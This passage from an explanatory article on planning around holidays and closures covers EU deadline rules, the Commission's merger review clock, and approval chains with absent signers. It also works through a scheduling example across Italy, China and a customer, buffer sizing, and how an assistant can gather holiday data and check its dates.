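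Spain also cancelled part of its August court break in 2020, making 11 to 31 August working time after the pandemic had slowed the courts. A lawyer who relied on the usual break that summer could have missed a deadline by weeks.

### When the judge is away

A planner can't tell when a court will rule from the dates when the parties' deadlines are suspended. Italy's Court of Cassation has held that the August suspension applies to the parties' deadlines but not the judges', Blitz Quotidiano reported. The 2014 reform, quoted in Zaccaria (2015), also treats judges' leave separately, shortening the suspension in one paragraph and giving judges 30 days of annual leave in another.

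Courts may also be quiet for longer than the law requires. QuotidianoPiù (2024) describes Italy's tax courts as inactive in August and mentions a customary buffer period on top of the break. A company that files its answer on 8 September has met its deadline, but the plan still needs an estimate of how long the judge will take to read it.

The plan can have separate entries for the filing deadline, which comes from the rules, and the expected date of the ruling, which comes from the court's hearing calendar and experience of similar cases. US courts can extend a filing deadline for good cause, though Rule 6 forbids this for several motions made after a judgment, including a motion for a new trial.

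### Offices that work to a legal clock

Some public offices have a fixed number of working days to decide. The planner can then calculate the latest decision date if the count leaves out the office's own holidays.

Regulation 1182/71 sets the default rules for periods in EU acts. It defines working days as all days except public holidays, Saturdays and Sundays. The day of the triggering event doesn't count. A period given in "days" includes weekends and holidays, but if it ends on one, it runs to the end of the next working day. Unlike the American rule, the regulation doesn't apply this extension to periods counted backwards.

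A less familiar provision requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days. Suppose an EU act gives the European Commission ten days from Wednesday 22 December 2027 to object to something. The tenth day is Saturday 1 January, so the deadline moves to Monday 3 January. The Commission's offices are closed from 23 to 31 December, which makes that Monday the only working day in the period, so the deadline moves again to Tuesday 4 January.

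Merger control shows how much this matters over a longer period. Companies planning a large merger may have to notify the Commission and wait for its approval. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) gives the first phase as 25 working days, starting on the working day after a complete notification. The Commission gets ten more working days if the companies offer remedies for a competition problem or a member state asks to take over the case.

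The table uses the European Commission's holidays for staff in Brussels. The 2027 dates come from its *Decyzja Komisji z dnia 23 lipca 2025 r* (2025), and the 2028 dates from its *Commission Decision of 10 July 2026 on public holidays in 2028* (2026).

| Notified | Commission holidays in the first phase | Last day of first phase | Calendar days after notification | Last day with ten extra working days |
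|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 3 March 2027 | 25, 26 and 29 March | Mon 12 April 2027 | 40 | Mon 26 April |
| Wed 1 September 2027 | None | Wed 6 October 2027 | 35 | Wed 20 October |
| Wed 1 December 2027 | 23 to 31 December | Fri 14 January 2028 | 44 | Fri 28 January |

Companies that notify the Commission in December wait nine days longer than those that notify in September, and companies that notify in March wait five days longer. The March delay is easier to overlook because the Commission is closed on Maundy Thursday, Good Friday and Easter Monday, and only Easter Monday is a public holiday in Belgium.

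An assistant that knew the Commission was in Brussels and used Belgian public holidays would give a finish date of 8 April for the March case, four days early, and 5 January for the December case, nine days early. The December error is larger because Christmas Day and New Year's Day both fall on Saturdays that winter, so neither removes a working day. If the companies had arranged to close the deal on 6 January, they would have to postpone it.

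"The EU" isn't precise enough either, because EU bodies keep different holidays. *Public Holidays for 2027* (BEREC Office, 2026) lists the holidays of the BEREC Office, an EU agency for telecoms regulation in Riga. Its staff get 17 days, as the Commission's do, but some are Latvian holidays. On 4 May 2027 the Riga office is closed and the Commission is open, and on 6 May, Ascension Day, it is the other way round.

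When a national authority reviews an application, the relevant holidays may be those recorded in the system that handles the application. The European Medicines Agency's *European Union Member State Public Holidays Recorded in CTIS* (2026) lists the holidays recorded for each country in the EU's system for clinical trial applications.

### What the clock leaves out

The Commission's deadline for deciding on a merger is unusually firm, because the law treats the merger as approved if the Commission doesn't decide in time. *EU Merger control Overview* reports that over 90 percent of notified deals are approved after the first phase, so most companies can plan around the first-phase deadline.

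The rest go to a second phase, which normally lasts 90 working days. If the Commission opened one on 14 January 2028, at the end of the December case, it would run until Tuesday 30 May, with seven Commission holidays during that period.

The time before the clock starts is harder to predict. According to Chambers, the first phase is the same length however complicated the deal is, so the Commission tends to do much of its work beforehand, while the companies are still discussing a draft notification with officials. The end of those discussions can't be calculated by counting working days. If the official handling the draft is away for three weeks in August, the companies may notify three weeks later, and the legal review period won't include that delay.

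Other offices publish a target and face no consequence if they miss it. A planner can use the same count to estimate when a permit with a "typical" processing time of 25 working days will be issued, but the estimate needs a buffer.

Committees can also cause delays because they decide only when they meet. Suppose an ethics committee meets on the first Tuesday of each month except August and requires papers two weeks in advance. A proposal submitted by 22 June 2027 goes to the meeting on 6 July. One submitted on 23 June goes to the meeting on 7 September, nine weeks after the July meeting, even if no committee member takes time off that summer.

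### Why one absence can stop a plan

One absent person can stop a plan even when the office is open. If a contract needs five signatures and one signer is away, the other four can't sign for them.

Suppose each of five approvers is away with probability 20 percent, independently of the others. The chance that all five are present is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33 percent, so the chance that somebody is missing is

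1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

If each of *n* approvers is away with probability *p*, the chance that at least one is away is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 20 percent, that chance is 36 percent for two approvers and 89 percent for ten. For a 90 percent chance that all five approvers are at work, each could be away only about 2 percent of the time.

An absence rate of 20 percent is high for an ordinary month. EU law guarantees employees at least four weeks' paid leave, and someone who takes 20 of the 261 weekdays in 2027 is away for about 8 percent of them. If five such people take their holidays independently, at least one is away on about one weekday in three. If each takes two of their four weeks in August, each is away for 10 of that month's 22 weekdays, and the chance that at least one is away on a given weekday rises to 95 percent.

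The 67 percent is the chance that the contract won't get all its signatures on the first day. The wait for the last signature depends on how absences are spread over time. If each approver had a 20 percent chance of being away each day, regardless of whether they were away the day before, as with scattered sick days, that wait would average less than one working day.

Leave comes in blocks, though, so an approver who is away on Monday will probably be away on Tuesday. If every absence lasts two weeks, the average wait rises to just over four working days, even when everyone gets the request at once. The absence rate is 20 percent in both cases, so a manager who knows only how many people are off, and not when they return, can't tell the two cases apart.

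### Asking one at a time or all at once

Many organisations send a document to one approver after another, which can turn several short absences into a long one. In this example, each person needs less than a day to approve a contract that is ready on Monday 19 July 2027:

| Approver | Away | Signs if all are asked at once | Signs if asked in this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget holder | Not away | 19 July | 19 July |
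| Lawyer | 19–30 July | 2 August | 2 August |
| Data protection officer | 2–13 August | 19 July | 16 August |
| Security manager | 16–27 August | 19 July | 30 August |
| Director | Not away | 19 July | 31 August |

Exactly one of the five is away on each working day from 19 July to 27 August, so the absence rate never rises above 20 percent. Asking everybody at once gets the contract approved on 2 August. Passing it down the list takes until 31 August, because it reaches each absent person just after that person has left. (The columns assume that only one person signs per day when the contract goes round in order.)

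Changing the order of signatures fixes this without simultaneous approval. The security manager, the data protection officer, the budget holder and the director could sign on four successive days from 19 July, and the lawyer on 2 August. The people about to leave should get the contract early, without waiting for the lawyer, who is already away.

Simultaneous approval works less well when one person's comments change the document. If the lawyer rewrites a clause about customer records on 2 August, the data protection officer has to approve the new version but is now away until 16 August. A director may also refuse to sign before the lawyer has. In these cases it may be better to ask everyone for comments early, settle the wording while they are all reachable, and collect the signatures afterwards.

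### Deputies and quorums

A deputy helps a great deal if the two people's absences are unrelated. Suppose each of the five approvers has a deputy who is also away 20 percent of the time. Each approver and their deputy are then away together 4 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one signature is unavailable falls from 67 to about 18 percent.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption that approvers and their deputies are absent independently of each other. Colleagues in the same team, with children at the same schools, may well want the same fortnight off. If a deputy is away half the time when the approver is, each signature is unobtainable 10 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five is unobtainable rises to 41 percent. A rule that an approver and deputy can't take leave at the same time would prevent these gaps, except those caused by illness.

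The deputy also needs authority to sign, access to the system and enough knowledge of the case to be willing to decide. An out-of-office message that names a colleague "for urgent matters" doesn't show that the colleague has any of these. A planner needs to know whether the deputy may approve this particular document at this value.

Another solution is to require fewer approvals. If any three of the five approvers are enough, the decision is blocked only when three or more are away, which happens about 6 percent of the time at the same 20 percent absence rate. Committees with a quorum work this way. This suits decisions where the members have similar knowledge, but a second approval from the budget office can't replace a lawyer's.

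### School holidays

The five-approver calculation assumes that each person chooses leave independently. School holidays break that assumption, with effects in two directions.

For a given amount of time off, shared holidays leave more days when everyone is present. If the five approvers are each away 20 percent of the time, at least one is missing on 20 percent of days when all their absences coincide, 67 percent when the absences are independent, and 100 percent when they never overlap, as in the contract example.

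When staff all take the same holiday, the effect is much like a closure. The approvers and their deputies are away together, so reordering the signatures doesn't help. A planner should check the date, because an absence rate averaged over the year will be too high for March and much too low for August.

Teams spread across several regions can be delayed by absences that fall one after another. German states stagger their summer holidays, with some starting in late June or July and Bavaria's usually running from around the beginning of August to mid-September. A contract that needs one signature in Hamburg and another in Munich might be held up by the first absence in July and the second in August, even though neither office would look empty at any point.

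### Looking for the delay in records

An organisation that logs when requests arrive and when it answers them can check whether holidays slow it down, but the result may depend on what it compares. The study of nursing journals mentioned at the start found almost no difference in median times between papers submitted in holiday months and those submitted in other months. The length of the process and the use of medians could both help explain that result.

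The study's holiday months (April, June to August and December) have 111 weekdays in 2027. If the reviewer in the first section's ten-day review is away for four weeks in August, requests sent on 29 of those days, or 26 percent, would be delayed, some by twenty working days. Requests sent on the other days would take the usual ten, so the median would be ten working days in both the holiday months and the rest of the year. A comparison of medians would therefore show no holiday effect, although a request sent on 20 July would take six weeks.

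The study's result therefore doesn't rule out a holiday delay in a two-week approval. Planners should group records of short tasks by the week the request arrived. Any delay will be clearer in the slowest tenth of answers than in the median. If requests from the second half of July regularly take until September, the planner has found an unannounced closure.

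## Calculating the finish date from everyone's calendar

Once a planner knows when each party works, they can find the finish date by counting working days. A wall calendar is enough for a short plan, and a spreadsheet or small program makes it easy to try many start dates.

Suppose a company needs a new part. An Italian partner designs it, a Chinese factory makes it, a ship carries it to the customer, and the customer tests it before accepting it.

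| Task | Who does it | Time needed | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Italian partner | 10 working days | 2–27 August 2027 |
| Production | Chinese factory | 20 working days | 25 January–19 February 2027 |
| Sea freight | Shipping company | 30 calendar days | Never |
| Acceptance | Customer | 5 working days | Never |

The partner, the factory and the customer work Monday to Friday. Each task starts on the responsible party's first working day after the previous task ends, and a ship is always ready to sail. The example leaves out all other holidays, including Christmas, New Year, Epiphany, Easter and China's Qingming, Labour Day, Mid-Autumn and National Day breaks. It also leaves out China's make-up working days.

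### The method

1. List the tasks and who does each one, including any waiting. Scheduling software lets a planner enter a wait as a "lag", an unnamed gap between two tasks. GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* recommends using a task instead, because people easily overlook a gap and nobody is responsible for it.
2. Give each party a working calendar. The factory's own dates matter here, because it closes for much longer than the official Lunar New Year holiday. For a plan starting on 4 January, a planner who used the official calendar, with its make-up days, would promise the part for 26 March, three weeks too early. GAO also advises entering a closure in the calendar instead of fixing a task's start date by hand. If the factory then changes its reopening date, the planner corrects one entry and the later dates move by themselves.
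3. Mark whether each task can stop for a closure and resume afterwards. Packing boxes usually can, but some chemical processes can't.
4. Start the first task on the proposed date and count only the days on which its party works. When the count reaches the time needed, move to the next task and the next party's calendar. A task that depends on several others starts after the last of them finishes.
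5. Repeat the calculation for other start dates.

### The formula

Franck, Neumann and Schwindt (2001), in *Project scheduling with calendars*, describe a calendar as a function b(t), which is 1 when the party is working and 0 during a break. If a task needs *p* units of working time and starts at time S, it is complete at

C(S) = min{ t ≥ S + p : ∫ b(τ) dτ from S to t = p }

In whole days, the finish date is the earliest day *t* for which

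b(S) + b(S + 1) + … + b(t) = p

For a design that starts on 26 July, the sum reaches five on 30 July, stays at five during the closure and reaches ten on 3 September.

In *Solving Parallel Machine Scheduling With Precedences and Cumulative Resource Constraints With Calendars*, Einspieler, Horn and colleagues (2025) calculate when a job ends by adding the length of every break it spans to its working time. The design needs ten days of work and spans a 30-day break, from Saturday 31 July to Sunday 29 August, so it takes 40 days. This calculation is a useful check on the day-by-day count.

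If a factory reopens slowly, the planner replaces the 0 or 1 for each day with a speed, such as 0.5 for half speed, and adds up the speeds until the total reaches *p*. *Cumulative Scheduling with Calendars and Overtime* (Cloutier and Quimper, 2024) describes commercial software that handles holidays this way, by setting the share of work done at each point in time.

In pseudocode, the method looks like this:

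```
finish(task, start):
    day = start
    done = 0
    repeat:
        if task cannot be interrupted and its party is closed on day:
            done = 0                 # start again after the closure
        done = done + speed(party, day)   # 0 on weekends and closures
        if done >= task.work:
            return day
        day = day + 1

for each start date to compare:
    day = start date
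    for each task in order:
        last = finish(task, day)
        day = last + 1
    print start date, last, last - start date + 1
```

Resetting `done` makes the program find the first period between closures that is long enough for the whole task. It also needs a limit on how far ahead it looks, in case no such period exists.

The pseudocode lets an uninterruptible task pause for weekends but not for closures. Under Franck and colleagues' stricter definition, it can't pause even for a weekend, so a factory that works Monday to Friday could never do a 20-day job. A planner therefore has to ask the supplier which kinds of break a job can be paused for.

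Some jobs can stop only after running for a certain time, which Franck and colleagues call the minimum execution time. If that minimum were six working days, a job ready to start at the factory on Monday 18 January would have to wait until 22 February, because only five working days remain before the closure.

In a spreadsheet, numbering the working days once is quicker than counting them again for every start date. If 4 January is the factory's working day 1, 18 January is working day 11. A 20-day job starting on 18 January finishes on working day 30, which is 12 March. Cloutier and Quimper's program uses similar running counts.

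### Five start dates

| Start | Design ends | Production ends | Ship arrives | Acceptance ends | Elapsed days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2026 | 25 December | 22 January | 21 February | 26 February 2027 | 75 |
| 21 December 2026 | 1 January | 26 February | 28 March | 2 April 2027 | 103 |
| 4 January 2027 | 15 January | 12 March | 11 April | 16 April 2027 | 103 |
| 1 March 2027 | 12 March | 9 April | 9 May | 14 May 2027 | 75 |
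| 26 July 2027 | 3 September | 1 October | 31 October | 5 November 2027 | 103 |

Elapsed days include both the start and finish dates. Three of the plans take four weeks longer because they run into a closure. Starting on 21 December instead of 14 December delays the finish by five weeks, one because of the later start and four because of the factory's closure.

The July plan also shows the risk of leaving out shorter holidays. Its last day of production, 1 October, is the first day of China's week-long National Day break. If the factory closed from 1 to 7 October and didn't work any make-up days, it would finish a week late, on 8 October, and the plan would end on 12 November.

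### Production that can't stop, or restarts slowly

In the plan that starts on 4 January, the factory completes five days of production before the closure and the other fifteen afterwards. If it can't interrupt production, it has to wait until 22 February to begin. Production then ends on 19 March, the ship arrives on 18 April and the customer accepts the part on 23 April, a week later than before.

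A slow restart has the same effect. Suppose the factory can interrupt production but works at half speed for the first two weeks after reopening. It completes five days' worth of work by 5 March and the remaining ten by 19 March, so this plan also ends on 23 April. If the factory can't interrupt production and also restarts slowly, the plan ends on 30 April.

### Does it help to wait?

In this model, starting a task later never makes it finish earlier, because every working day available from 11 January is also available from 4 January. A task that can't be interrupted may have to wait for a long enough period between closures, but starting later doesn't make an earlier period available. Because this is true of every task, it is also true of the whole chain.

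Route planners use the same rule for traffic. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) calls it the non-overtaking or "first-in first-out" property, which means that a car that leaves later can't arrive earlier. *Efficient Optimal Planning in non-FIFO Time-Dependent Flow Fields* (2019) explains that when the rule holds, waiting along the way never helps a traveller arrive sooner.

Waiting can still shorten the elapsed time. *KAYROS* (2026), a report on software for planning delivery routes, gives the example of a van that returns at hour 8 if it leaves at any time from hour 0 to hour 2. Leaving at hour 2 shortens the trip from eight hours to six, but software that compares only arrival times ranks all these departures equally.

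The factory's closure has a similar effect on the plan:

| Start | Finish | Elapsed days | Days between design and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 23 April | 103 | 30 |
| 18 January | 23 April | 96 | 23 |
| 25 January | 23 April | 89 | 16 |
| 1 February | 23 April | 82 | 9 |
| 8 February | 23 April | 75 | 2 |

A planner can find the latest start date by counting backwards from the finish date, as one of the algorithms by Franck and colleagues does. To finish on 23 April, the customer must begin testing on 19 April, so the ship must leave by 20 March. The factory must therefore start by 22 February and the designer by 8 February.

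The finish date matters most when a customer is waiting or a contract has a deadline. Elapsed time matters when an unfinished plan ties up something expensive, such as a rented laboratory, a project team or money already paid to the designer. But an early start also leaves room for delays, which elapsed time doesn't measure. A design that starts on 11 January can run four weeks late without delaying production, whereas one that starts on 8 February has no working days to spare.

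Sometimes a long gap between tasks is not allowed. Suppose the factory's price is valid for 30 days after the factory receives the design. If the design starts on 11 January, the factory receives it on 22 January and begins production 31 days later, after the price has expired. Starting the design on 12 January solves this without delaying the finish. Franck and colleagues handle such cases with a maximum time lag, which limits the time between the start of one task and the start of another.

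Waiting until after a closure to start a job can also make the plan finish earlier if stopping and restarting the job takes extra work. Suppose the design runs from Friday 8 January to Thursday 21 January. The factory could do one day of production before the closure, but cleaning and resetting the machines afterwards would take three days. The factory would then need 22 working days after reopening, and the plan would end on 29 April. If it waited until 22 February to start production, it would need only 20 working days, and the plan would end on 23 April. The model must include a restart task to capture this.

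### Which delays affect the finish

A task's float is the time it can slip without delaying the plan. Scheduling software often defines the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finish date, as the tasks with the least float. This can be misleading when the tasks follow different calendars.

Mosaic Projects' *Calendars and the Critical Path* gives the example of a material that cures seven days a week, followed by work done only on weekdays. If the curing ends on Thursday, neither task has any float. If it ends on Friday, the project finishes a day later, but the curing now has two days of float because the next task can't start until Monday. The delay makes the curing look less urgent, since slipping again to Saturday wouldn't change the finish date.

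GAO warns that differences between calendars can break the critical path into pieces. It recommends following the longest path through the plan instead, because that doesn't depend on float. For a short plan, a planner can add one day to each task in turn and recalculate the finish date each time. In the plan that starts on 11 January, an extra day of design doesn't move the finish date, but an extra day of production moves it from 23 to 28 April.

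### When two tasks need the same person

The method assumes a party can begin a task as soon as the previous one ends. If two tasks need the same engineer or machine, somebody has to decide which goes first.

Suppose the Italian partner has one engineer, who on 19 July has a ten-day design and a five-day report to fit around the August closure. The engineer will finish both jobs on 3 September in either order. But if the engineer does the design first, it will be ready on 30 July, and the factory can start in August instead of September. The planner can calculate the dates for each order and choose the better one.

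This soon becomes impractical, because five tasks can go in 120 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million. *Fifty years of research on resource-constrained project scheduling explored from different perspectives* (Artigues, Hartmann and Vanhoucke) reports that a computer can quickly find the shortest schedule if staff and machines are unlimited. With limited resources, however, some test projects with only 60 tasks have gone without an exact solution for almost 30 years. Franck and colleagues note that the problem is hard even without breaks, so the calendars aren't the main source of difficulty.

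Software therefore often uses rules of thumb that give a good schedule without guaranteeing the best one. Franck and colleagues tested five such rules on 1,080 artificial projects, each with 100 tasks and five limited resources, in which breaks took up 20 percent of the time. The best rule was to calculate the latest date each task could start without delaying the project, then schedule the task with the earliest such date first. Including calendars made the calculation take about ten times as long on average.

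A planner also has to know whether a paused task keeps its equipment. In Einspieler and colleagues' model for the packaging industry, a job paused while its machine is down frees other shared resources. Cloutier and Quimper assume that a paused job keeps them, which suits work such as refitting a ship, where moving heavy equipment out and back would be unnecessary work. In *APEX*, Grumbach and Görlitz (2026) let the user choose for supporting resources, so that, for example, a clamp can stay on a part overnight while the worker goes home. If the Italian partner leaves a half-tested part on a shared test bench in August, nobody else can use the bench.

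An AI model can operate this kind of scheduling software. Grumbach and Görlitz gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra eight requests to compare scenarios for a small invented factory or change its rules or plans, repeating each request three times. The model completed all 24 sessions, and the saved schedules passed independent checks. The scheduling program chose and calculated the dates, so the test doesn't show how well the model would do that by itself.

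### Ways to avoid or shorten the delay

Suppose the company has planned to start on 4 January and the customer thinks 16 April is too late. The main options are:

| Option | Finish | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 16 April | The customer's agreement |
| Start on 14 December | 26 February | An order three weeks earlier and no delay before the closure |
| Do half of production during the design | 2 April | Ten days of factory work that don't depend on the design |
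| Split the order | 26 February for a quarter, 16 April for the rest | Finished parts before the closure, two shipments and two acceptance tests |
| Use a factory that stays open | 19 March | An approved supplier that works equally fast |

Starting earlier helps most if production then finishes before the closure. Starting on 14 December, three weeks earlier than planned, brings the finish forward by seven weeks. Starting on 21 December, two weeks earlier than planned, brings it forward by only two weeks.

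Reordering tasks can help even when the company can't start sooner. The factory can't make the finished part without a design, but it may be able to prepare tools or make a standard component. If ten of its twenty days of work don't depend on the design, it can do them from 4 to 15 January. It then does five more days of work before the closure and the last five afterwards, so the plan ends on 2 April. GAO recommends dividing long tasks on the critical path into smaller ones to find such opportunities.

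If the order is for many identical parts, the company can ask the factory to send the ones it finishes before the closure. The factory would have worked five of its twenty days by then, so it could send about a quarter of the order on 23 January. This works only if the factory completes the parts in batches. If it cuts all the metal first and assembles everything at the end, it will have no finished parts to send in January.

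Another supplier can save four weeks if it stays open and works at the same speed. The original factory would finish on 12 March, and there are 40 working days between 18 January and that date. A new supplier could be slower and still save time, but only if it can complete both its approval and production in fewer than 40 working days. It should also have different closures from the original factory, and a factory in Vietnam may close at the same time.

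Overtime is another option, but how much time it saves depends on the closure. If the plan starts on 21 December, the factory is five working days short when it closes. Working five weekend days in January would let it finish on Saturday 23 January, and the plan would end on 1 March instead of 2 April. The factory would need enough staff so that nobody has to work 20 days in a row. If the plan starts on 4 January, working the last weekend before the closure saves no time, because the ship arrives on Friday 9 April instead of Sunday 11 April and the customer still begins testing on Monday.

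Accepting the later date may be the cheapest option if the customer doesn't need the part in March. The company should tell the customer as soon as it has calculated the date, while both can still change their plans. If another week's delay is acceptable, the company can start the design as late as 8 February and finish on 23 April. Starting later ties up its money for less time but removes the spare time before production.

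### How much buffer to add

The size of a buffer depends on how much later the work finishes when random delays push it into a closure. A planner can estimate this by including all the closures in the calendars, adding possible delays to the tasks, and calculating a finish date for each case.

Suppose the design and production together have a 60 percent chance of losing no time, a 25 percent chance of losing two working days and a 15 percent chance of losing five. (These figures are invented, but a planner could estimate them from similar jobs.) To have at least an 80 percent chance of keeping its promise, the company has to allow for the two-day delay:

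| Start | No delay | Two days lost | Five days lost | Date to promise | Buffer in calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | 19 February | 25 February | 26 February | 25 February | 6 |
| 14 December 2026 | 26 February | 1 April | 2 April | 1 April | 34 |
| 1 March 2027 | 14 May | 20 May | 21 May | 20 May | 6 |

The same two-day delay calls for a buffer of 34 days if the plan starts on 14 December, but six days for either of the other start dates. With the 14 December start, production is due to end on the last working day before the closure, so any unfinished work has to wait until the factory reopens on 22 February. If the plan starts a week earlier, production can slip by five working days and still finish before the closure, so the company can promise the part five weeks sooner.

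The average delay would be a poor guide to the buffer for the 14 December plan. The plan has a 60 percent chance of finishing on 26 February, but if any time is lost it will finish in April or later. Adding the average delay of about 14 days would move the promised date to 12 March without improving the chance of meeting it, and even a promise of 31 March would be no safer.

For a larger plan, a computer can draw random delays thousands of times and run the forward calculation for each draw. It can also use the probabilistic calendars from the first section. *Business Process Simulation* (2024) describes a version with different patterns for different months. The simulation would show how often a few absences push production past the last day before a closure.

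GAO prefers a single buffer at the end of the plan, but it allows a separate one before an important step that depends on several outside contributions. A long closure is another good reason for a separate buffer. In the example, five spare working days before 25 January can prevent a five-week delay that the same five days at the end of the plan couldn't absorb. The company still needs a buffer at the end for delays at sea or during acceptance, which the calculation above leaves out.

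GAO distinguishes a buffer from float, which comes from the order and dates of the tasks. In the plan that starts on 11 January, the four weeks between design and production protect against a late designer but not a late ship, so the planner shouldn't count them as part of the buffer for the whole plan. The planner has to remove the old buffer before repeating the simulation, or it will distort the new estimate.

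The plan that starts on 14 December is risky even if everyone works as expected, because the example ignores Christmas. If the Italian partner takes only Christmas Day off, the design ends on Monday 28 December and the factory still has one day of production to do when it closes. It finishes that work on 22 February, and the customer accepts the part on 31 March instead of 26 February. If the factory also closes on New Year's Day, acceptance moves to 1 April. With both holidays in the calendars, the company has to start by Friday 11 December to finish production before the closure, and that leaves no spare days.

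## Getting a plan that allows for closures, and checking it

An assistant can do most of this calculation if it knows when the plan starts, who works on it and where they are. If the request leaves these out, the assistant will probably guess. According to *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), models trained to follow instructions tend to answer open-ended requests directly and fill the gaps with assumptions.

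### What to put in the request

The user should give today's date, the start date, the deadline and, for each outside party, its city and the time it needs. Naming only the country may not be enough, because many regions have their own holidays. The user should also mention any office that only has to approve the purchase, since its fiscal year-end can hold up everyone else.

Here is an invented request from a company that sells pumps:

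> Today is 7 December 2026. Please plan an order for a pump housing. I want production to start on 18 January 2027, and the customer must accept the part by 25 March 2027. A factory in Ningbo, China, needs 15 working days to make it. Air freight takes 7 calendar days. A laboratory in Berlin, Germany, needs 10 working days to test it. The customer in Leeds, England, needs 5 working days to accept it. Everyone works Monday to Friday and can pause the work for a closure. Before you plan anything, tell me which missing facts could change the finish date. Then give me a table with a row for each party, showing when it is closed, where you found the dates, and when the plan would finish if that party stayed open. Mark each date as confirmed by the party, official or estimated. Also give me the latest start date that meets the deadline.

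The third paragraph asks for the missing facts separately because a model may notice a gap when asked to look for one but ignore it when asked for an answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that the same model can show quite different awareness of ambiguity depending on whether the prompt asks it to answer a question or analyse it.

### An invented plan, corrected

Suppose the assistant skips that step and replies with the dates in the second column below, plus a reminder that Lunar New Year is on 17 February. The user then asks the factory, which says it will be closed from 30 January to 21 February.

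| Task | Assistant's dates | Calendar error | Corrected dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production in Ningbo | 18 January–5 February | 17 February was the 2026 date of Lunar New Year, and the plan omits the factory's closure | 18 January–26 February |
| Air freight | 6–12 February | None, but it now starts three weeks later | 27 February–5 March |
| Tests in Berlin | 15–26 February | The later dates include 8 March, a public holiday in Berlin but not in most of Germany | 9–22 March |
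| Acceptance in Leeds | 1–5 March | The later dates include Good Friday and Easter Monday | 23–31 March |

The assistant's plan seemed to leave almost three weeks to spare, but the corrected one misses the deadline by six days. The problems in Berlin and Leeds appear only after the user corrects the first error, so adding the factory's delay to the original finish date isn't enough. Moving that date by three weeks would give 26 March, Good Friday.

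The table of closures that the user asked for should look like this:

| Party | Closed | Source | Finish if it stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo factory | 30 January–21 February | Confirmed by the factory | 5 March |
| Berlin laboratory | 8 March | Official list for Berlin | 30 March |
| Leeds customer | 26 and 29 March | Official list for England | 29 March |

The last column shows which date most needs checking. The plan gains one day if the laboratory turns out to work on 8 March, but 26 days if the factory stays open.

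The latest start that meets the deadline is Thursday 14 January, with no days to spare. Starting on Monday 11 January is much better, because the factory then finishes on its last day before the closure and the customer accepts the part on 26 February.

### Choosing data and tools

People who build assistants can supply some of this information themselves, so that users don't have to write such careful requests. Each method leaves something out:

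| Method | What it provides | What it can't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the date and the user's location in the prompt | Today's date and the user's country | The location and closures of other parties |
| Connecting a holiday database | Public holidays by country and often by region | Company shutdowns, purchasing cut-offs and changes since the last update |
| Running code for the count | A reliable count of working days | The closures to skip |
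| Searching the web | Recent notices and any shutdown dates that companies publish | Unpublished dates, or any guarantee that a page is right |
| Asking the user one question | Dates the user knows or can find out | Dates that nobody has asked the supplier for |

The first method takes little effort, and no assistant should plan without today's date. Some assistants can also see the user's own calendar. *Google Brings Calendar To Personal Intelligence In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported in July that Google had connected its calendar to AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, starting in the United States. That calendar can show that the user is away on 8 March, but it will show that a factory in Ningbo is closed only if the user has entered the closure.

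Vacanza's *Holidays*, a free Python programming library, generates government-designated holidays for 250 country codes. A program using it must specify the right region, or it will miss regional holidays such as 8 March in Berlin. Nager.Date's *Public Holiday API*, a service that programs can query, includes a field showing whether a holiday applies nationwide.

A holiday in the database may still be a working day. Vacanza's *Holiday Categories* separates public holidays, which typically give people time off, from officially recognised days on which they still work. An assistant that treats both as closures will make the plan too long.

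Databases can also be out of date. In June 2026, HolidayDB's *Public holidays in 2027 in China* listed the Spring Festival break as ending on 11 February, with no working Sundays. The official notice in November extended the break to 13 February and added two working Sundays. A plan based on the June listing would have a five-day job starting on 1 February finish on Friday 12 February, when an office that follows the official calendar is still closed. The Python library python-holidays includes a note that China's dates need checking every year, three weeks before the year ends.

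A builder can reduce the risk by having the database return the source of each date, when someone last checked it, and whether it is official or estimated. PublicHolidays.cn's *Public Holidays* gave the same Spring Festival dates as HolidayDB but labelled them an estimate until the official notice came out. An assistant that saw the label could warn the user.

Code should do the counting. A calendar tool greatly improved GPT-4o's date conversions in tests by Miao and colleagues, and a similar approach can help with everyday scheduling. In *Can AI help avoid scheduling on weekends, holidays*, a post on the forum of Asana, which makes project-management software, Matt5 describes spending hours each week moving a manufacturer's tasks off weekends and holidays by hand. Someone suggests in a reply that the AI be given a table of task durations to look up, so that it doesn't have to calculate them.

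Public holiday data isn't enough to plan the pump order, because the factory's own closure isn't in any public calendar. If the assistant had every official holiday right, including the working Sunday on 31 January, and counted the days correctly, it would have production ending on 4 February, the last day before the official break, and the whole plan ending on 4 March. That is a day earlier than its first answer and 27 days before the true finish.

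The most direct way to find that closure is to ask the user, and the question should be about whichever date could shift the finish date the most. *Asking What Matters* (2026) took a similar approach to software tasks, using 700 incomplete requests to estimate how strongly each kind of missing information was associated with success, and also considered whether users could answer the questions.

A user may well not know the factory's shutdown dates, so it helps to ask a question the user can forward, such as "When does the factory stop production for Lunar New Year, and when does it restart?" The assistant can look up the date of the holiday without asking.

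### When a web search returns the wrong year

Web search can find a notice published last week, but it can also find a page that states the wrong date as fact. DocShipper's *Chinese New Year 2026* (2025), a planning guide from a logistics firm, puts the holiday on 29 January 2026, which is the 2025 date with the wrong year. In 2026 the holiday fell on 17 February, and the official break ran from 15 to 23 February, as Beijing Municipal Government's *9 Days off in a Row For Upcoming Spring Festival Holiday* (2026) confirms.

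The guide bases a detailed timetable on this error. The timetable shows factories reopening gradually between 5 and 15 February, although the official break only began on the 15th. An importer who relied on it might have expected production to resume just as workers were leaving.

The page lists 29 January 2026 as a Wednesday, but that date was a Thursday, and 29 January fell on a Wednesday in 2025. The page also mentions both the Year of the Horse and the Year of the Snake, another sign that something is wrong. An assistant can use one line of code to check the weekday of every date it finds, which would catch many dates copied from another year.

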